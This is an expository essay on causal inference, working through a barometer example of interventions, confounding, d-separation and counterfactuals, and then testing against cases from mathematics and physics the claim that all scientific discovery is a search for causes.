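# Causal inference as a model of scientific discovery: interventions, confounding and automated experimenters

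## Causal models and the difference between seeing and doing

Causal inference is the study of how to find out what causes what, and how strongly, from data and assumptions about where the data came from. Statisticians, computer scientists, epidemiologists, economists and philosophers all work on it. They distinguish observational data, which record a system that nobody has disturbed for the study, from interventional data, which record how a system behaved after someone set or changed part of it from outside. Many of them also think that making a scientific discovery means uncovering a causal mechanism, and that the mathematics of causal inference, in the form developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosophers Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines, describes how scientists do this. If they are right, the same mathematics should apply to a computer program that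 runs its own experiments. Judging this claim requires a little probability theory and a few definitions, nearly all of which can be introduced using a barometer as an example.

Falling air pressure moves a barometer's needle and also brings storms. The needle therefore predicts storms without causing them. Philosophers have long used this example to test theories of causation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses it to separate real from spurious causes. Suppose the pressure is low on 30% of days and high on the rest, the needle follows the pressure exactly, and the probability of a storm is 0.8 on low-pressure days and 0.1 on high-pressure days.

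### Probability without causes

The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the probability that both hold divided by the probability that B holds. A low needle and a storm occur together with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the needle is low with probability 0.3, so P(storm | needle low) = 0.24 / 0.3 = 0.8. Over all days, the probability of a storm is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. Two events are independent when learning that one occurred does not change the probability of the other. The needle and the storm are not independent, since seeing a low needle raises the probability of a storm from 0.31 to 0.8.

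The needle and the storm are, however, conditionally independent given the pressure. On low-pressure days, the probability of a storm is 0.8 whatever the needle reads. Philosophers say that the pressure "screens off" the needle from the storm.

Someone with a complete log of barometer readings and storms could forecast storms very well without knowing whether nailing the needle in place would prevent them. Similarly, Pearl (2009) notes in *Causal inference in statistics* that the joint distribution of symptoms and diseases does not show whether curing the symptom would cure the disease. The laws of probability relate the parts of one distribution to each other, but they do not determine how the distribution would change if somebody intervened. That information has to come from causal assumptions.

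### Graphs and equations

One way to write such assumptions down is a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly causes, and no loops. The barometer's graph is:

needle ← pressure → storm

Leaving an arrow out of a causal model is a stronger assumption than including one. An arrow only allows for an influence, which may turn out to be weak, whereas omitting the arrow from needle to storm commits the modeller to the claim that the needle has no direct influence on storms.

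A structural causal model adds the quantities. It consists of a set of variables, an equation giving each variable from its direct causes and a noise term, and a probability distribution over the noise. The noise stands for everything that the modeller has left out. For the barometer, let U₁ and U₂ be two independent random numbers, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1:

- pressure = low if U₁ is at most 0.3, and high otherwise
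- needle = pressure
- storm = yes if U₂ is at most 0.8 (when the pressure is low) or at most 0.1 (when it is high)

Each equation represents a mechanism, the process by which a variable's direct causes produce its value. The variable on the left gets its value from the terms on the right, so "needle = pressure" and "pressure = needle" make different claims, although in algebra they are equivalent. Pearl credits the geneticist Sewall Wright with seeing in the 1920s that the equals sign doesn't show this direction, and with drawing arrows beside his equations to show it.

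### Setting a variable from outside

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. In the model this means striking out one equation, the one for X, and writing X = x in its place. All the other equations stay as they were. Forcing the needle down by hand replaces "needle = pressure" with "needle = low", and in the graph it removes the arrow from pressure to needle. The equations for pressure and storm are untouched, and the needle does not appear in either of them. Hence

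P(storm | do(needle = low)) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31,

which is just the probability of a storm on any day. Seeing a low needle raises the probability of a storm to 0.8, while making the needle low leaves it at 0.31. The table shows where the two numbers come from.

| Pressure | Needle if left alone | Needle after do(needle = low) | Storm | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | yes | 0.24 |
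| low | low | low | no | 0.06 |
| high | high | low | yes | 0.07 |
| high | high | low | no | 0.63 |

Conditioning on a low needle means discarding the bottom two rows and rescaling the rest, which gives a storm probability of 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.06) = 0.8. Intervening to set the needle low keeps all four rows and overwrites only the needle's entry in each, so the probability of a storm is the sum of the first and third rows, 0.24 + 0.07 = 0.31.

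The general rule works on the joint distribution, the probability of every combination of values. If the graph has no loops and the noise terms are independent of one another, the joint distribution is a product with one factor for each variable, namely its probability given its direct causes (researchers call this the causal Markov condition). For the barometer:

P(pressure, needle, storm) = P(pressure) × P(needle | pressure) × P(storm | pressure)

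An intervention on the needle deletes the needle's factor and leaves the others alone:

P(pressure, storm | do(needle = low)) = P(pressure) × P(storm | pressure)

With more variables, we still drop the factor of every variable the experimenter sets, and substitute the chosen values wherever those variables appear as causes of others. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, trace the formula to work Robins published in 1986; Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines later arrived at it independently under another name, as did Pearl. The formula is useful in practice because every factor on the right can come from observational data. Someone with the right graph and a weather log that includes pressures can calculate the 0.31 without manipulating a barometer.

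Seeing and doing sometimes give the same probability. Deleting the factor for pressure gives P(storm | do(pressure = low)) = 0.8, the same as P(storm | pressure low), because nothing in this model that influences the pressure also influences storms by another route. The two probabilities differ for the needle because it shares a cause with the storm, which statisticians call confounding. The difference does not depend on the needle being perfectly accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives a noisier example, in which a hidden potassium deficiency makes a woman likely both to eat bananas and to get migraines. Eating a banana does not raise her risk, but the probability of a migraine is about 0.65 given that she has eaten one and 0.26 if somebody makes her eat one.

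In practice, researchers usually attempt a do-operation with a randomised trial. A coin flip decides who takes the drug, so the patient's education or insurance, which would ordinarily affect the choice, no longer does. The attempt can fail if the intervention still depends on the variable's usual causes. An experimenter who checks the pressure and then sets the needle to match has not cut the arrow from pressure to needle, so the needle will still predict storms. The attempt also relies on the assumption that the intervention leaves the other equations unchanged, which Wang and colleagues call autonomy. Their example of a violation is a treatment that changes how patients behave or report their symptoms, which would alter the equation for the outcome as well as the one for the treatment.

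### Reading independences off a graph

A causal graph also implies which variables should be independent of which, and under what conditions. To see how, the barometer needs some company. Suppose that a harbour closes whenever there is a storm or a dockers' strike, and that strikes fall on 10% of days whatever the weather:

needle ← pressure → storm → closure ← strike

Air pressure affects both a barometer's needle and the chance of a storm. This structure, in which one cause has two effects, is called a fork. The two effects are dependent, but they become independent given their common cause.

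Pressure, storm and closure form a chain. The harbour closes on 82% of low-pressure days and 19% of high-pressure days, so pressure and closure are again dependent. But once we know whether there is a storm, also knowing the pressure doesn't help us predict whether the harbour will close. Conditioning on storm, the middle variable, removes the dependence here too.

Storm, closure and strike form a collider, where two arrows meet, and a collider behaves in the opposite way. Storms and strikes are independent, but on days when the harbour is closed, the probability of a storm is about 0.82. If the dockers are on strike, the strike already explains the closure and the probability falls back to 0.31; if they are at work, a storm is certain. Conditioning on a common effect has made two unrelated causes dependent. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, and Pearl illustrates it with two fair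 coins, which become dependent when a witness reports that at least one came up tails.

The rule that puts these cases together has the name d-separation, with "d" for "directional". Take two variables and a set C of other variables on which one conditions. A path between the two is any sequence of arrows that joins them, whichever way the arrows point. C blocks the path if either of the following holds:

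- the path contains a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in C
- the path contains a collider, and neither the collider nor anything it causes, directly or indirectly, is in C

If C blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given C in every distribution the model can produce, whatever its equations are.

The barometer needle and the dockers' strike illustrate the rule. The only path between them runs through the collider at closure, so when C is empty the path is blocked and the two are independent. Adding closure to C opens the path. On days when the harbour is closed, the dockers are on strike about 12% of the time if the needle is low and 53% of the time if it is high, although neither causes the other. Adding pressure to C as well blocks the path again, this time at the fork.

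Observational data can contradict a causal model mainly by violating these independences. If needle readings and strikes were dependent in a long and complete record of days, the graph would be wrong somewhere. Inferring d-separation from independence is less safe, because variables that a graph does not d-separate may still be independent by accident. The barometer is an example. The needle copies the pressure exactly, so anyone who has read the needle learns nothing more about storms from the pressure, yet the graph does not imply this. Researchers who infer graphs from data usually assume that such accidents do not occur, an assumption called faithfulness.

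### Three levels of question

Pearl sorts the questions one can ask about a system into three levels, and the barometer supplies one of each.

- Association: the needle is low, so how probable is a storm? (0.8)
- Intervention: if someone pushes the needle down, how probable is a storm? (0.31)
- Counterfactual: yesterday the pressure was low and there was a storm, so would there have been one if the pressure had been high?

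The counterfactual question is about a particular day, so the calculation has to use what happened on that day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a three-step procedure. The first step is to update the noise using the observations. There was a storm under low pressure, so U₂ was at most 0.8. The second step is to replace the equation for pressure with "pressure = high". The third is to calculate the probability of a storm from the changed equations and the updated noise. A storm under high pressure requires U₂ to be at most 0.1, which is an eighth of the remaining range, so the counterfactual probability is 0.125. The corresponding interventional probability, for a day about which nothing is known, is 0.1.

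The second and third levels can differ by far more than that. Wang and colleagues borrow an example in which a person stands to win $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly, says "heads" and loses. Guessing heads is as good a policy as guessing tails, so the effect of the intervention is zero. But given how the coin landed, guessing tails would have won $10,000.

The levels form a hierarchy because answers on a lower level do not in general settle questions on a higher one. If the barometer's arrows ran needle → pressure → storm, the model could, with suitable equations, give the same four probabilities as before for an undisturbed system, and no amount of weather records could distinguish the two models. But they differ on interventions, because in the second model pushing the needle down gives a storm with probability 0.8. Experiments likewise do not in general settle counterfactuals.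 If we change the storm equation so that high-pressure storms occur when U₂ is above 0.9 instead of below 0.1, every observation and experiment on these variables comes out as before, but the answer to the counterfactual about yesterday drops from 0.125 to zero. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) prove that for almost all structural causal models, in a precise mathematical sense, data from one level leave questions on the next level open, so answering those questions requires some knowledge of the causal structure.

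### Where the theory came from

The oldest part of the theory is path analysis, which Wright invented in 1918. Dong (2024), in *Wright's path analysis*, works through Wright's study of coat colour in guinea pigs. Wright drew the causal graph from what he knew of Mendelian inheritance and used measured correlations to solve for the strength of each arrow. He attributed 42.2% of the variation in a randomly mated stock to heredity and 57.5% to irregularities of development. Few statisticians took notice until social scientists rediscovered the method decades later. A second line began in 1923, when Jerzy Neyman described randomised experiments in terms of potential outcomes. Each patient has one outcome with the treatment and another without it, and nobody observes both. Donald Rubin extended the idea to observational studies in 1974. Pearl came to the subject from artificial intelligence, where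 he wanted computers to reason about evidence as doctors and other experts do. In the early 1990s Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, at Carnegie Mellon University, reached very similar mathematics from the philosophy of science. Pearl regards the other approaches as special cases of his own, while Wang and colleagues call them complementary and, in many cases, translatable into one another. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, who used the mathematics to study how children learn, recalls in *Causal Models and Cognitive Development* (2021) that it contradicted a slogan of the early 1990s, which held that there was a logic of confirmation "but no logic of discovery".

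## The argument that scientific discovery is a search for causes

The slogan that Gopnik recalls had eminent supporters, including the philosopher Carl Hempel, who claimed in the 1950s that no algorithm could discover a scientific theory because real theories introduce concepts that do not reduce to observations. Glymour recounts this in *An Outline of the History of Methods of Discovering Causality*, an undated history for students who were designing causal-discovery algorithms and knew nothing of the history of scientific method. Glymour thinks the algorithms have since refuted Hempel, because by 1993 Spirtes had one that could sometimes detect a common cause nobody had measured, and an unmeasured cause does not reduce to observations.

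Such an algorithm belongs to a logic for discovering causes. Whether it also belongs to a logic of scientific discovery depends on how much of scientific discovery is finding causes, and some writers think all of it is.

### Who makes the claim

The claim that scientific discovery is a search for causes goes back to Aristotle. Wallace (1972), in *Causality and Scientific Explanation*, traces it into the Middle Ages, when scholars defined science as knowledge through causes (*scientia est cognitio per causas*) and used the definition to distinguish science from other kinds of knowledge. In one of Aristotle's examples, the planets do not twinkle, and whatever does not twinkle is near, so the planets are near. Aristotle accepted this inference but thought it gave only "knowledge of the fact", since a planet's steady light does not make it near. Reasoning from the planet's nearness to its steady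 light gives the higher kind of knowledge, "knowledge of the reasoned fact", because the nearness causes the steady light.

According to Wallace, science stopped being a search for causes when empiricists began to doubt that anyone could know causes, and positivists restricted science to data and the correlations among them. The positivist view prevailed by the early twentieth century. Wallace wanted to reverse this, and admitted that his thesis was "unusual, if not controversial". He argued that scientists are sure that blood circulates and that atoms exist, but that the standard accounts of scientific method could not explain how anyone had come to know this.

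Aristotle's word for cause, *aitia*, covered much more than an arrow in a causal graph does. He counted a thing's material, its form or definition, its purpose and whatever set it in motion as causes, and only the last of these closely resembles a cause in Pearl's sense. He even gives a geometrical example, in which doctors know that round wounds heal slowly but it takes a geometer to know why. Aristotle leaves out the reason, which may be that wounds close from the edge and a circle has the shortest edge for its area. A medieval author who wrote that science is knowledge through causes therefore meant something closer to "science explains things", which gives little support to a claim about mechanisms and interventions.

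Glymour's outline takes its motto from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson: "Discovery is what science is all about". The motto does not mention causes, and Glymour's subject is how people have tried to discover causes, not whether science discovers anything else. He comes closer to the claim in his lecture slides, *Causal Discovery by Computer* (Glymour, 2015), where he imagines a joking conversation with the statistician R. A. Fisher that includes the lines "Science is about causation" and "Causes can only be discovered by experiment". The reply to the second line brings up the cause of the planets' motions, which nobody found by experimenting on planets.

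Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines had a more technical aim. *Bayes Arrows*, 3:16 AM's interview with Glymour, describes their programme of the 1990s as finding workable search algorithms, working out which causal structures are indistinguishable, and predicting the results of interventions when the structure is only partly known. All of this concerns how to find causes once one has decided to look for them. Pearl's claims are also limited in scope. His 2009 survey opens by saying that most studies in the health, social and behavioural sciences address causal questions, which leaves out physics, chemistry and mathematics. Pearl (2020) calls his approach to the history of statistics "unabashedly Whiggish", meaning that he judges the past by what came later, and insists that nobody can understand that history without the modern theory of causation. This is a strong thesis, but it is about statistics,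 which is only one of the tools of science.

The boldest statements of this view come from recent work on artificial intelligence. *CausalEvolve* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that uses a language model to improve programs over many rounds, and says that scientific discovery is essentially "about revealing the underlying causal mechanism". *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests language-model agents as experimenters in simulated games, on the grounds that discovery "fundamentally relies on uncovering causal relationships". Both papers cite other works for the claim but do not argue for it. *CausalEvolve* cites the second volume of Wallace's book and Glymour's outline. *CausalGame* adds Hanson, Thomas Kuhn, Pearl and the book by Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines.

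These citations are weak evidence that scientific discovery is a search for causes. Wallace wrote a history of causal explanation, and Glymour wrote a history of methods for finding causes. Both chose most of their cases for being causal, so the cases do not show that discoveries in general are causal, just as a visit to a hospital does not show how common an illness is. An engineering paper does not need to prove its working assumptions, but somebody has to argue for this claim if it is to guide the design of automated scientists.

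### The argument in four steps

One can assemble an argument from what these writers say about science:

1. Science seeks knowledge that explains what happens, guides action and still holds when conditions change.
2. Correlations alone do not supply such knowledge.
3. Causal models express the knowledge that does.
4. Scientists obtain this knowledge by the means that the theory of causal inference describes.

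Conclusion: scientific discovery is the uncovering of causal mechanisms.

The barometer example illustrates the middle steps of the argument. Predicting whether storms would still come if somebody nailed the needle down requires a causal model, because a log of needle readings and storms does not contain that information.

The first premise combines three aims. Wallace takes one of them, explanation, from Ernest Nagel, who wrote in 1961 that the distinctive aim of science is to answer "Why?". The other two appear in the *CausalGame* paper, which contrasts knowledge of how a system would change under interventions with correlations that hold only while the process behind the data stays fixed. Premises 2 and 4 are partly empirical, since observational data reveal some causes under suitable assumptions, and psychologists have studied how people choose experiments.

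Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. Suppose that correlations fail to explain, guide action and carry over to new conditions, and that causal models succeed. Something else might succeed too. To reach the conclusion we would have to add that only causal models supply this sort of knowledge, and also that science makes no discoveries of any other sort. I will call these additions into question below by looking at particular discoveries, but it matters first how strong the conclusion is meant to be. There are three versions:

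- The universal version: every scientific discovery is the uncovering of a causal mechanism.
- The central version: uncovering causal mechanisms is the main kind of scientific discovery, and other kinds matter mostly because they contribute to it.
- The modest version: causal inference is a useful model of part of scientific discovery.

One clear counterexample refutes the universal version. The central version can survive counterexamples, but its defenders need a way to count discoveries or rank their importance. The modest version only requires that the model fit many cases. The universal version would be a reason to build every automated scientist around a causal model, whereas the modest version is a reason to do so for some problems.

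### Mathematical proofs

Mathematics is the clearest counterexample to the universal version. Euclid proved more than two thousand years ago that there are infinitely many prime numbers. If you multiply together the primes in any finite list and add 1, dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1. The result's prime factors are therefore missing from the list, so no finite list is complete. Programs now find proofs too. In describing how language models can automate scientific discovery, the *CausalGame* paper mentions mathematical proofs that go beyond decades of human effort.

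Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes is not a causal claim, whether a person or a program discovers it. Nobody can make 7 composite and observe the effect on other numbers, so the intervention do(X = x) does not apply. There is no noise term, and no sample of data from which to estimate anything. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, also distinguishes mathematicians, who establish their claims by proof, from empirical scientists, who establish theirs by experiment.

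Chen, Liu and colleagues cannot defend the universal version by saying that mathematics is not a science, although that is a reasonable use of the word "science", because *CausalEvolve* includes mathematical problems among its four "scientific discovery tasks". One task is to fill a 29 × 29 grid with 1s and −1s so that the resulting matrix has the largest possible determinant. Another is to choose a step function that does well on a certain inequality, and a third is to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The fourth is to improve an agent that answers questions from a mathematics competition.

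Chen, Liu and colleagues treat running a candidate circle-packing program as an intervention and its score as the effect. This is a legitimate description of the search. Whether adding a certain optimisation routine raises the score is a causal question, and an experimenter could answer it by adding the routine and changing nothing else. But the resulting discovery is a packing of circles, which contains no causal mechanism and whose merits do not depend on how anybody found it. The content of a discovery may therefore have nothing to do with causes, even if the work of making it involves a lot of causal reasoning.

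### Explanations without causes

The philosopher Marc Lange argues, most fully in *Because Without Cause* (2016), that empirical facts, like mathematical ones, can have non-causal explanations. If he is right, limiting the universal version to the empirical sciences would not remove every exception. In his example, a mother tries to divide 23 strawberries equally among her three children, without cutting any, and fails because 23 is not divisible by three. Her motives and hand movements are causes of what happened, but they do not matter to the explanation, since she would have failed whatever she did.

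Glymour's outline works through a more substantial example from the history of astronomy. Ptolemy had noticed a regularity in the motions of Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. Over a long period, the number of years equals the number of times the planet travels round the sky, relative to the stars, plus the number of times it stands opposite the Sun. For Mars, 79 years contain about 42 circuits and 37 oppositions. Ptolemy had no explanation for this, but Kepler explained it by supposing that a year is one orbit of the Earth around the Sun, a circuit is one orbit of Mars, and an opposition occurs whenever the Earth overtakes Mars. If the Earth goes round 79 times while Mars goes round 42 times, the Earth must overtake Mars 37 times, just as a runner who completes 79 laps of a track while a rival completes 42 must overtake the rival 37 times.

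Kepler's explanation rests on the physical hypothesis that the Earth moves around the Sun, but it leaves out what keeps the planets moving and would work equally well whatever the cause. It also applies to new cases, since the same calculation works for any two bodies circling a common centre in the same direction. So an explanation can satisfy at least two of the aims in premise 1 without describing a mechanism.

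Conservation laws raise the same difficulty at the foundations of physics. Physicists usually explain the conservation of energy by a theorem that Emmy Noether published in 1918, which connects conserved quantities with symmetries. Energy is constant if the laws governing a system do not change over time. A mass m on a spring of stiffness k shows how this works. When the mass is at position x and has velocity v, its energy is

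E = ½mv² + ½kx²

If the stiffness is constant, the rate of change of E is v(ma + kx), where a is the acceleration. Newton's second law gives ma = −kx, so the bracket is zero and E stays constant. If the stiffness varied over time, a term ½x²(dk/dt) would remain and energy would not be conserved.

Lange points out that gravity and electricity both conserve energy. Deriving this separately from the equations for each force would make it look like a coincidence. If energy conservation constrains what forces there could be, it is no coincidence, and any undiscovered force will conserve energy too. Lange classifies this kind of explanation as non-causal because it does not work by describing what any particular force does.

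Glymour gives two more examples, from optics. Light bends when it passes from air into glass, and the sines of its angles to the perpendicular stay in a fixed ratio. Glymour regards this sine law as a regularity that does not express a causal relation. In 1657 Pierre de Fermat derived it from the principle that light takes the quickest route between two points. Suppose that light starts at height a above the surface, ends at depth b below it, travels a horizontal distance d, and crosses the surface at a horizontal distance x from the start. With speeds v₁ in air and v₂ in glass, the journey takes

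T(x) = √(a² + x²)/v₁ + √(b² + (d − x)²)/v₂

The travel time T is shortest where its derivative is zero, which is when sin θ₁/v₁ = sin θ₂/v₂. This is the sine law. It would be a very odd causal explanation, because the point where the light enters the glass depends on where the light will end up. Glymour therefore counts Fermat's derivation as non-causal too.

He seems right about Fermat, but the sine law is a less clear case. Anyone with a lamp can shine a beam onto glass at 30°, see it bend to about 19° inside, and then use the law to predict the result at another angle. If a causal relation is one that lets us predict what happens when we set a variable from outside, the sine law describes one, even though it doesn't explain what makes the light bend. The number of discoveries that count as non-causal therefore depends on how strictly we define a cause.

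James Woodward, in *Making Things Happen* (2003), offers a way to unify all these cases. Woodward thinks an explanation answers "what if things had been different?" questions. Causal explanations do this by describing what would happen under interventions, but Woodward notes that some explanations answer similar questions where an intervention makes no sense. For example, the stability of the planets' orbits depends on space having three dimensions. Physicists can calculate that stable orbits would be impossible in four-dimensional space with a corresponding law of gravity, but nobody can set the number of dimensions to four. The other examples also answer such questions. With 24 strawberries, each child would have received eight, and if Mars had made 40 circuits in 79 years, there would have been 39 oppositions.

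This is an attractive account of what the explanations have in common, but it does not show that all scientific discovery is a search for causes. It makes discovery a search for what depends on what, and causal dependence is only one kind of dependence. A structural causal model can represent a change in the stiffness of a spring, which an experimenter could bring about, but not a change in whether the fundamental laws vary over time. Lange would add that Woodward has missed what makes the strawberry explanation good. Lange thinks it is good because the mother's failure was inevitable, and more strongly so than any causal law could have made it.

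### Kinds, objects and constants

Other discoveries tell us how to classify things, that something exists, or how large a quantity is. According to Glymour, Aristotle considered classification as important as the search for causes. The greatest success of classification is probably Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table of 1869. Mendeleev arranged the elements by atomic weight and chemical behaviour, left gaps where the pattern implied undiscovered elements, and predicted their properties. Gallium, discovered in 1875, closely matched one of his predictions. Physicists did not discover the electron until 1897, so the table guided research and fit new substances for decades before anyone knew the mechanism behind it.

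A defender of the central version can reply that Mendeleev's table was a step towards the theory of electron shells, which does explain it. But chemists in 1875 knew without that theory that Mendeleev had discovered something. A better reply is that the table rested on a great deal of causal knowledge. According to Glymour, chemists came to identify an element as a substance that they could not break down by heating, distilling or filtering. They therefore had to intervene on a substance and rule out other explanations of the result before they could put it in a table.

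The early history of machine discovery contains similar cases. King gives most prominence to DENDRAL, a program developed at Stanford from the 1960s, which worked out the structure of molecules from the pattern of fragments they left in a mass spectrometer. Its output only described a molecule's structure, but to produce it the program had to reason from the fragments back to the structure that caused them. King also describes BACON, which looked for equations by testing whether ratios or products of measured quantities were constant. This is enough to recover Kepler's third law, that the cube of a planet's average distance from the Sun is proportional to the square of its period. For Jupiter, which is 5.20 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is and takes 11.86 years to go round, the cube of the distance is 140.6 and the square of the period is 140.7. This calculation doesn't show whether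 the distance determines the period, the period determines the distance, or something else determines both.

Discovering an object is rather different, because an observer usually has to identify the object as the cause of some observations. Galileo inferred that Jupiter has satellites from the changing positions of four "stars" beside it. He and some of his critics disagreed about what produced the spots they saw on the Sun. He took them for something like clouds, while the critics argued that they were small planets passing in front of it. Particle physicists face the same problem. In 2012 two teams at the CERN laboratory near Geneva announced the discovery of the Higgs boson after finding more collisions of a certain energy than known processes would produce, and they had to show that neither chance nor a fault in their detectors was responsible. They concluded that a particle exists,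 but their argument for it was entirely about what caused the extra collisions.

The measurement of constants fits the causal picture best. In 1798 Henry Cavendish used a wire to hang a rod with a small lead ball at each end, moved two large lead balls from one side of the rod to the other, and measured how far it turned. From this he calculated that the Earth is 5.48 times as dense as water, and later physicists used the experiment to obtain the gravitational constant. Since air currents could also turn the rod, Cavendish shut the apparatus in a room and watched it from outside through a telescope. In causal-model terms, he was estimating a number in an equation whose form he already knew and protecting the estimate from other causes of the same effect.

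Experimenters rely on causal reasoning even when they are testing a symmetry. Until the 1950s most physicists assumed that the laws of nature do not distinguish between left and right. Chien-Shiung Wu and colleagues tested this in a 1957 experiment on radioactive cobalt. They cooled the cobalt to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero, lined up the spins of its nuclei with a magnetic field, and counted the electrons that came out in one direction. If nature treated left and right alike, the count should have been the same whichever way the spins pointed, but more electrons emerged against the direction of the spin than along it. The difference reversed when Wu's group reversed the field, and it disappeared when the cobalt warmed up and the spins fell out of line. This ruled out the possibility that the counter was more sensitive on one side. Wu's group discovered the failure of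 a symmetry rather than a mechanism, but they established it by setting one variable, observing another and excluding rival causes.

### Does physics look for causes?

Bertrand Russell went further than the objection that some discoveries are not causal, and argued that the advanced sciences do not look for causes at all. His essay *On the Notion of Cause, with Applications to the Free-Will Problem* responded to the philosopher James Ward, who had complained that physics neglects causes. In the essay's wording, as quoted by The Spectator (1913), Ward apparently thought that "the business of science" should be the discovery of causes, which is very nearly the claim under discussion here. Russell answered that physics has stopped looking for causes because "there are no such things". He held that the law of causality, like the monarchy, survives only because people wrongly suppose that it does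 no harm.

Russell's main target was the principle "same cause, same effect". For the principle to be useful, the cause has to be an event that can happen more than once, such as putting a penny in a slot machine. But some time must pass between cause and effect, and in that time an earthquake might wreck the machine before the ticket comes out. We could include the absence of earthquakes in the cause, along with the absence of everything else that might interfere, but the cause would then be so complicated that it would probably never happen again, and we could not apply the principle. Russell concluded that a science which relied on it would be "utterly sterile".

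He added that sciences leave such principles behind as they improve. The observation that unsupported bodies fall is useful at an early stage, but physicists want to know how fast they fall, which depends on the shape of the body, the density of the air, the latitude, the altitude and even the positions of the Sun and Moon. Physics ends up with equations connecting quantities at different times. Given the state of the solar system today, astronomers can calculate its past as easily as its future, and the equations do not identify either as the cause of the other.

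The first of these arguments does not apply to causal models, because their causes are variables that can take many values, not types of event that must recur exactly. An earthquake that interferes with a slot machine is part of the noise, and the model allows for it in the probability it gives of getting a ticket. Variables entered the study of causes long before Russell. Glymour traces the idea to fourteenth-century scholars who connected causes and effects by mathematical proportions. He rejects the view, which he attributes to the historian Stillman Drake, that the mathematicians of Galileo's time gave up causes in favour of mathematical relationships. Galileo worked out the mathematics of falling bodies, but Glymour doubts that he ever stopped believing that the height from which a body falls is a cause of its speed.

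Russell's point about direction is harder to answer. For a body that falls from rest in a vacuum, the speed v and the height h satisfy v² = 2gh, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The equation gives the height from the speed just as well as the speed from the height. The asymmetry appears when somebody intervenes. Dropping the body from a different height changes its speed, but hitting it with a bat as it falls does not change the height from which it fell. But this requires somebody outside the system to intervene. Pearl himself has observed that if a model included the whole universe, interventions would disappear, and causality with them. So if fundamental physics aims at laws for the universe as a whole, Russell may have been right about it.

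Nancy Cartwright's *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies* (1979) contains the best-known reply to Russell. TIAA, an insurer for teachers, had written to Cartwright that its policyholders lived longer on average than people insured elsewhere. She had no reason to doubt this, but buying a policy would not make her live longer. The association is presumably due to the sort of people who become teachers. We cannot use laws that only state which things go together to distinguish an effective strategy for living longer from an ineffective one. Since the difference is objective, Cartwright concluded that we need causal laws as well.

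Cartwright's argument strongly supports the part of premise 1 that concerns action, because nobody can choose well between treatments, policies or designs without some idea of what causes what. It gives less support to the other parts. An astronomer can predict an eclipse to the minute but cannot prevent it, and most people would still call the method of prediction a discovery.

### Causation as folk science

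In *Causation as Folk Science*, Norton (2003) develops a more recent version of Russell's view that tries to respect both sides. He opposes causal fundamentalism, the belief that cause and effect govern nature and that each science has to find the particular form they take in its own field. Norton argues that if requiring a science to be causal restricts what it can say about the world, we should be able to state the restriction, but every attempt so far has failed. If the requirement restricts nothing, then calling a science causal praises it without adding to its content.

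Most of Norton's evidence is historical. Seventeenth-century thinkers rejected Aristotle's final causes. Newton found it absurd that one body should act on another across empty space, yet by the nineteenth century physicists had grudgingly accepted that gravity works this way. By then many philosophers had reduced causation to determinism, the thesis that the present state of the world fixes its future. In the 1920s quantum theory replaced determinism with probabilities. The most complete description of an atom of radium-221, which has a half-life of 30 seconds, gives only a probability of one half that it will decay in the next 30 seconds. Philosophers then proposed that causes merely raise the probability of their effects. Norton compares these changing notions of causation unfavourably with energy, which physicists and chemists measure on one scale and can follow as it passes from one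 form to another.

Norton thinks that even Newtonian physics breaks the rules. The best known of Norton's examples is a point mass that slides without friction on a dome of a special shape. Let r be the distance of the mass from the top, measured along the surface. In suitable units, Newton's second law for the mass is

d²r/dt² = √r

If the mass starts at rest on the top, one solution is that it stays there forever, with r = 0. Another is that it stays there until some time T and then slides off, with r = (t − T)⁴/144 from then on. Differentiating this twice gives (t − T)²/12, which equals the square root of r, so the equation of motion holds for every choice of T. The mass could therefore sit still for a century and then start to move without a push, and nothing in its earlier state would determine when. This shows that Newton's laws alone do not guarantee that every change has a cause.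 It is less clear how much the dome shows about the world, because nobody could build a surface that is infinitely curved at the top.

Norton thinks scientists can keep talking about causes. He compares causes to caloric, the fluid that physicists once identified with heat. Caloric does not exist, but as long as heat and work are not converted into each other, heat behaves as if it did, and an engineer can safely calculate on that basis. Similarly, general relativity does not treat gravity as a force, yet treating it as one in the solar system gives almost exactly the right answers. For Norton, causes are as real as caloric and gravitational force, and belong to a "folk science" that our best theories justify using within limits. Ross and Spurrett (2007), in *Notions of cause*, likewise try to preserve something close to Russell's conclusion while explaining why scientists still appeal to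 causes. PhilPapers' *Causal Eliminativism* calls the view that causation exists only above the level of fundamental physics "neo-Russellianism", and notes that Russell himself later became more tolerant of causal language in science.

Norton's dilemma does little damage to causal inference as most researchers practise it, because it concerns the general thesis that nature is causal. A particular causal graph is not empty in the way he describes, because it implies that certain variables are independent and predicts the effects of interventions, and either could prove false. An epidemiologist who discovers that a drug prevents strokes has discovered something whether or not causes are fundamental. Norton's argument does count against the claim that all scientific discovery is a search for causes, since that would require physicists working on the deepest laws to be looking for causal mechanisms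 too.

### How much of the claim survives

The claim that all scientific discovery is a search for causes is false. Conservation laws, the failure of mirror symmetry and the periodic table are counterexamples, and so is Euclid's theorem if mathematics counts as science. One could define "cause" broadly enough to cover all of these, as Aristotle's word perhaps did, but then the theory of Pearl and of Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines would no longer describe what the word refers to.

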